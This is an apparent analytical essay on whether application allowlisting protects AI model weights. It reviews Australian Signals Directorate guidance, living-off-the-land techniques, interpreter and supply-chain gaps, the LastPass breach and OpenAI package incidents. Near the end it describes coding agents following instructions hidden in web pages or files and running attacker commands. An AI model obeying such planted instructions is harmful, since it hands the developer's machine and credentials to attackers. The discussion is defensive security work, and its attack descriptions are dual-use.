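In *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, gives allowlisting and seven other measures its highest effectiveness rating, "essential". It rates EDR two steps lower and puts signature-based antivirus software in the bottom group. The ratings are expert judgements based on the agency's experience of responding to incidents and testing government networks.

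The Australian Signals Directorate's *‘Top 4’ Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2013) estimates that allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrator rights would together mitigate at least 85% of the intrusion techniques the agency's operations centre responded to. The agency didn't estimate each measure's share, so the figure doesn't show how much allowlisting contributes. The figure also counts techniques, not attacks, and it dates from July 2013, when the main concern was emails and web pages that infected office workstations.

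A comparison of similar organisations with and without allowlisting would be better evidence, but the agency doesn't report one. RAND doesn't give a figure for allowlisting alone either.

In more detailed guidance, last updated in 2017, the Australian Signals Directorate (2010) more modestly describes allowlisting as "a reasonable barrier" to incidents of low to moderate sophistication, depending on the product, its settings and which folders users can write to. Anthropic's claim to block "less sophisticated malware" is very similar, so Anthropic's wording may reflect the usual professional view of allowlisting more than any weakness in its own list.

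### What gets past an allowlist

Attackers can avoid the allowlist by using programs that are already on it, a technique called living off the land. For example, the Windows tool for managing security certificates can also download files. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies usually allow such tools, so their use raises no alert. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends adding Microsoft's blocklist of commonly abused programs to the allowlist's protection, which works for tools nobody needs.

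For the tools people do need, EDR that examines each command is a better defence than allowlisting. Ongun and colleagues trained a classifier on commands from Microsoft's endpoint security product, some of which analysts had labelled as harmful or harmless. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 96%. Detection is harder on real networks, because administrators and developers use the same tools legitimately and can set off many false alarms.

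Scripts create a similar gap. An interpreter such as Python runs code from a text file, so a company that approves Python may be approving any Python script. Some allowlisting tools check scripts too, but not every kind. In 2013, the Australian Signals Directorate noted that Microsoft's AppLocker could restrict PowerShell scripts but not Perl scripts or Java files. It later advised blocking ordinary users from Windows' built-in script engines where testing shows that this wouldn't significantly harm the business. An AI company can't block its researchers from using Python, so it would do better to run untrusted scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to important passwords or data.

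An attacker can also exploit a flaw in an approved program, for instance with a web page that makes the browser run hostile code. That code runs inside the browser, so the attacker doesn't have to start a new program that the allowlist could block. Prompt patching is the better control for known flaws, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants companies to deal with the most dangerous ones within 48 hours. No patch exists for a zero-day, so the company has to limit what a compromised browser can reach.

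Fast patching also carries a risk, because an attacker may have tampered with the update. If the attacker got into the supplier's build system, the update may carry the supplier's genuine signature, and a publisher rule will allow it. A hash rule blocks the new version until someone approves it, but a reviewer who sees a valid signature will probably approve it. Build provenance can expose an update that didn't come from the expected build system. Waiting a few days before installing new releases also helps, since someone else may discover the tampering first. The company then needs a faster route for urgent security fixes.

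Allowlisting doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password on another computer. Physical security keys protect against this much better, especially if the company also refuses connections from devices it doesn't manage.

Insiders don't need malware either, since they usually already have an account and access. To stop insiders from stealing data, the Australian Signals Directorate prioritizes controls on removable storage and outgoing data, and adds allowlisting only if employees are likely to have hacking skills and tools. Many engineers at an AI company have the skills, but they are also the most likely to have exceptions to the allowlist. Requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights, as Anthropic does, protects against a dishonest engineer regardless of what software is on the laptop.

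### The LastPass breach

In 2022, an attacker stole a backup database from LastPass, which makes a password manager. The case resembles a theft of model weights in some ways, because the company kept a valuable file in cloud storage and only a few engineers had the means to open it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reconstructed the attack in *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

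To read the database, the attacker needed an encrypted storage key, a second key to decrypt it, and an access key for the company's Amazon cloud storage.

| What the attacker did | Could allowlisting have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Compromised a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, which included the encrypted storage key | Unknown, because investigators couldn't establish how the attacker got in |
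| Exploited a known flaw in outdated Plex media software on a senior engineer's home computer | No. The company didn't control that computer, and an allowlist there would have had to approve Plex |
| Installed a keylogger, which captured the engineer's master password | Possibly, but only with an allowlist on the home computer |
| Used the password and a stolen "trusted device" cookie to open the engineer's work vault remotely | No. The attacker was logging in from elsewhere |
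| Took the other two keys from the vault and downloaded the database | No. The cloud service received valid keys |

The keylogger was the only step that allowlisting was clearly suited to stop, but it ran on a home computer, which an allowlist on company laptops wouldn't have covered. Even an allowlist on the home computer might have failed, because the flaw in Plex let the attacker run commands remotely, and a keylogger written as a script could have run through an approved interpreter.

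The engineer was one of four people whose work vaults held the decryption key. LastPass let employees open their work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to their personal accounts, so one master password opened both. The company banned linked accounts in May 2023. By the end of 2024, it had given all employees company-owned mobile devices and adopted a policy against using personal devices for work without explicit approval.

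An allowlist on engineers' laptops protects the weights only if engineers can't reach them from anywhere else. An AI company can enforce this by tying access to a key stored in each laptop's hardware. A cookie is weaker because an attacker can copy it to another machine, as happened at LastPass. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined LastPass about £1.2 million for failings that exposed the personal data of some 1.6 million UK customers, though it saw no evidence that the attacker had read the encrypted contents of their vaults.

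### Malicious packages on developers' machines

Developers build most software partly from packages, bundles of reusable code downloaded from public registries. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that malicious packages from TanStack, a popular set of open-source web development tools, had compromised two employees' devices. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that a hacking group exploited weaknesses in the publishing process to distribute 84 such packages.

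According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or accessed user data.

OpenAI doesn't mention whether the devices had an allowlist. An allowlist might have blocked any separate program that the malware downloaded, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the package itself. JavaScript packages usually run through Node.js, an interpreter that a web developer's allowlist has to include.

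OpenAI writes that newer package manager settings, including a minimum age for new releases, would have prevented the download. OpenAI was still rolling these settings out, and the two devices didn't have them yet. An allowlist that covers most of a company's laptops has the same weakness, since an attacker needs only one laptop that it doesn't cover.

The affected repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's own apps. Malware signed with one of them could pass an allowlist that trusts OpenAI as a publisher. This was the second time in six weeks that OpenAI's signing certificates had been put at risk. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first incident, in which an automated process for signing OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained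 the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no malware signed with its certificates in either incident.

Python, the main language of machine learning, has the same problem. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, October 2026) analysed a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to AI models. The release stole credentials through startup hooks, code that runs whenever Python starts. A developer who installed the package could therefore trigger the theft by running an unrelated Python script, and an allowlist that checks only programs would allow it because Python itself is approved.

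### What it costs to run

The Australian Signals Directorate rates allowlisting as high in upfront cost and medium in both upkeep and likely user resistance. EDR has a medium upfront cost and low user resistance, which may be one reason companies often choose it first.

Most of the upkeep is reviewing new programs. A hypothetical AI company with 500 technical staff who each need one new program every two weeks would get 250 requests a week. At half an hour each, the company would need about three full-time reviewers. If each program got the thorough security review that RAND asks for at SL4, and a review took two working days, it would need about 100. Many requests would be for programs that someone had already reviewed, so the company would need fewer reviewers than this, but the difference in staffing helps explain why a company might settle for checking the vendor's name.

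Staff also lose time when the allowlist blocks something they need. A build can fail because it calls a new, unapproved version of a tool, and the developer may spend an hour looking for a mistake in the code before finding the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate has seen allowlisting clash with another vendor's anti-malware product, which launched itself under a random filename to hide from malware. It also recommends checking the allowlist after installing new software, because an installer can create folders in an approved location that let users, and therefore malware, save and run programs.

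In *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System*, Norman and Koehler (2017) simulated these delays at a hypothetical government agency. The simulated employees need different kinds of software for different jobs, and their jobs may change. At first, an employee who lacks a program adopts whichever one is most popular among their contacts. Once allowlisting starts, they must send a request to one of two central offices, which takes time to process it and may refuse.

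Norman and Koehler compared two ways to start allowlisting, with a single central list of known good programs or with a separate list for each computer based on what it already had. They also varied the number of computers, the speed of reviews and how much the work changed. They ran the simulation 6,144 times, with each run covering about seven years.

Allowlisting made the agency slower to adapt. In some runs the queue of requests surged and then shrank, while in others it kept growing. Review speed mattered most, and the number of computers also had a large effect. The choice of starting list and the pace of change in the work mattered less over time than Norman and Koehler had expected. They concluded that an agency would need very well-staffed review offices, at least initially, and that this would be extremely expensive.

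The model doesn't estimate delays at a real company. Norman and Koehler hadn't formally validated it against real data, and most of their results come from a network of 200 computers, although the agency they imagined had more than a million. Its finding that slow reviewers produce long queues is also unsurprising. The model includes no malware, so it can't show whether the extra security is worth the delay. Its employees wait for an answer, but real employees may move the work to a personal laptop, where the allowlist doesn't apply.

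### Researchers and coding agents

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests starting allowlisting with senior executives and their assistants, who are likely targets and usually run only a few programs. At an AI company, many of the people with access to the weights are researchers and engineers, who run far more programs. A compiler rule can allow the programs they compile, but they also install unfamiliar packages that run as scripts, and they need interpreters that can run almost anything.

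Coding agents add to the problem. These are AI systems that write code, run commands to test it and install whatever packages they need, often on the developer's own machine. They mostly work through a command shell, an interpreter and a package manager, all of which the allowlist already approves. An agent may read a web page or file in which an attacker has hidden instructions. If it follows them, the attacker can run commands on the laptop without delivering a program.

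Agents probably make monitoring harder too. They can issue far more commands than a person, including some a developer would rarely type, so EDR has more unusual but harmless activity to sort through. Asking the developer to approve each command would help at first, but someone who has approved 200 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. It seems safer to run agents in a sandbox that holds no credentials for the weights, as the draft SL5 standard proposes for AI-run experiments.

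### How exceptions widen the gaps

Suppose the allowlist blocks a new compiler on the evening before a deadline. The security team can review the compiler the next day or exempt the researcher's build folder immediately. The exemption is quicker and will prevent similar failures later. But it also lets malware saved in that folder run, and it will outlast the deadline unless someone remembers to remove it. Approving only that version of the compiler, on one laptop and for one week, would give an attacker much less opportunity, but it takes more work and the researcher may need another approval the following week.

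Norman and Koehler warn that an automated approval system could refuse programs people need or approve ones with security flaws. They also suggest that technically skilled users could approve their own requests. At an AI company, those users could include nearly everyone with access to the weights, and an attacker who tricked one of them could get malware approved.

Australian government figures suggest how much difference strict rules make. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 57% of government bodies reached Level 2 or higher for allowlisting in 2022–23, on a maturity scale from 0 to 3. The share fell to 36% the next year, then rose to 48% in 2024–25. In November 2023, partly because attackers were increasingly living off the land, the agency began requiring annual rule reviews and Microsoft's blocklist at Level 2. The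 fall therefore probably happened because many bodies that had previously qualified hadn't taken these steps, not because allowlists got weaker. The figures come mainly from the bodies' own survey answers, so actual coverage could be lower.

### Why a leaky allowlist can still help

Supporters of allowlisting can argue that it is worth having despite these gaps, because it leaves attackers with fewer methods, which defenders can watch more closely. Some evidence for this comes from Ongun and colleagues, who write that attackers turned to living off the land as antivirus and other endpoint defences got better at catching malicious files. Those defences mostly detect malware and don't rely on an allowlist, but the shift suggests that attackers change their methods when files become harder to use.

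Watching the remaining methods is feasible, at least for a very large company. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google tested on tens of thousands of machines. Broad rules pick out commands that might be part of an attack, such as those that could give an outsider remote control. A machine-learning classifier then discards most false alarms, and analysts' verdicts on the remaining alerts help retrain it. The system reduces as many as 250 billion events a day to a handful of tickets for people to investigate.

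That small number depends on the classifier's threshold, which Google sets according to how many tickets its analysts can handle, and it doesn't show how many attacks the system misses. Momeni and colleagues do report that the share of alerts that were correct generally rose over time.

The argument for a partial control is strongest for a laptop used for email, documents and web browsing, where a command shell opening is unusual enough to investigate. On a researcher's laptop, shells and interpreters run all day, so an attacker has more approved tools to use and is harder to distinguish from legitimate activity. An AI company could recover much of the benefit by moving builds, package installation and coding agents to isolated machines that can't reach the weights, and keeping a short, strictly enforced allowlist on laptops with access to the weights.
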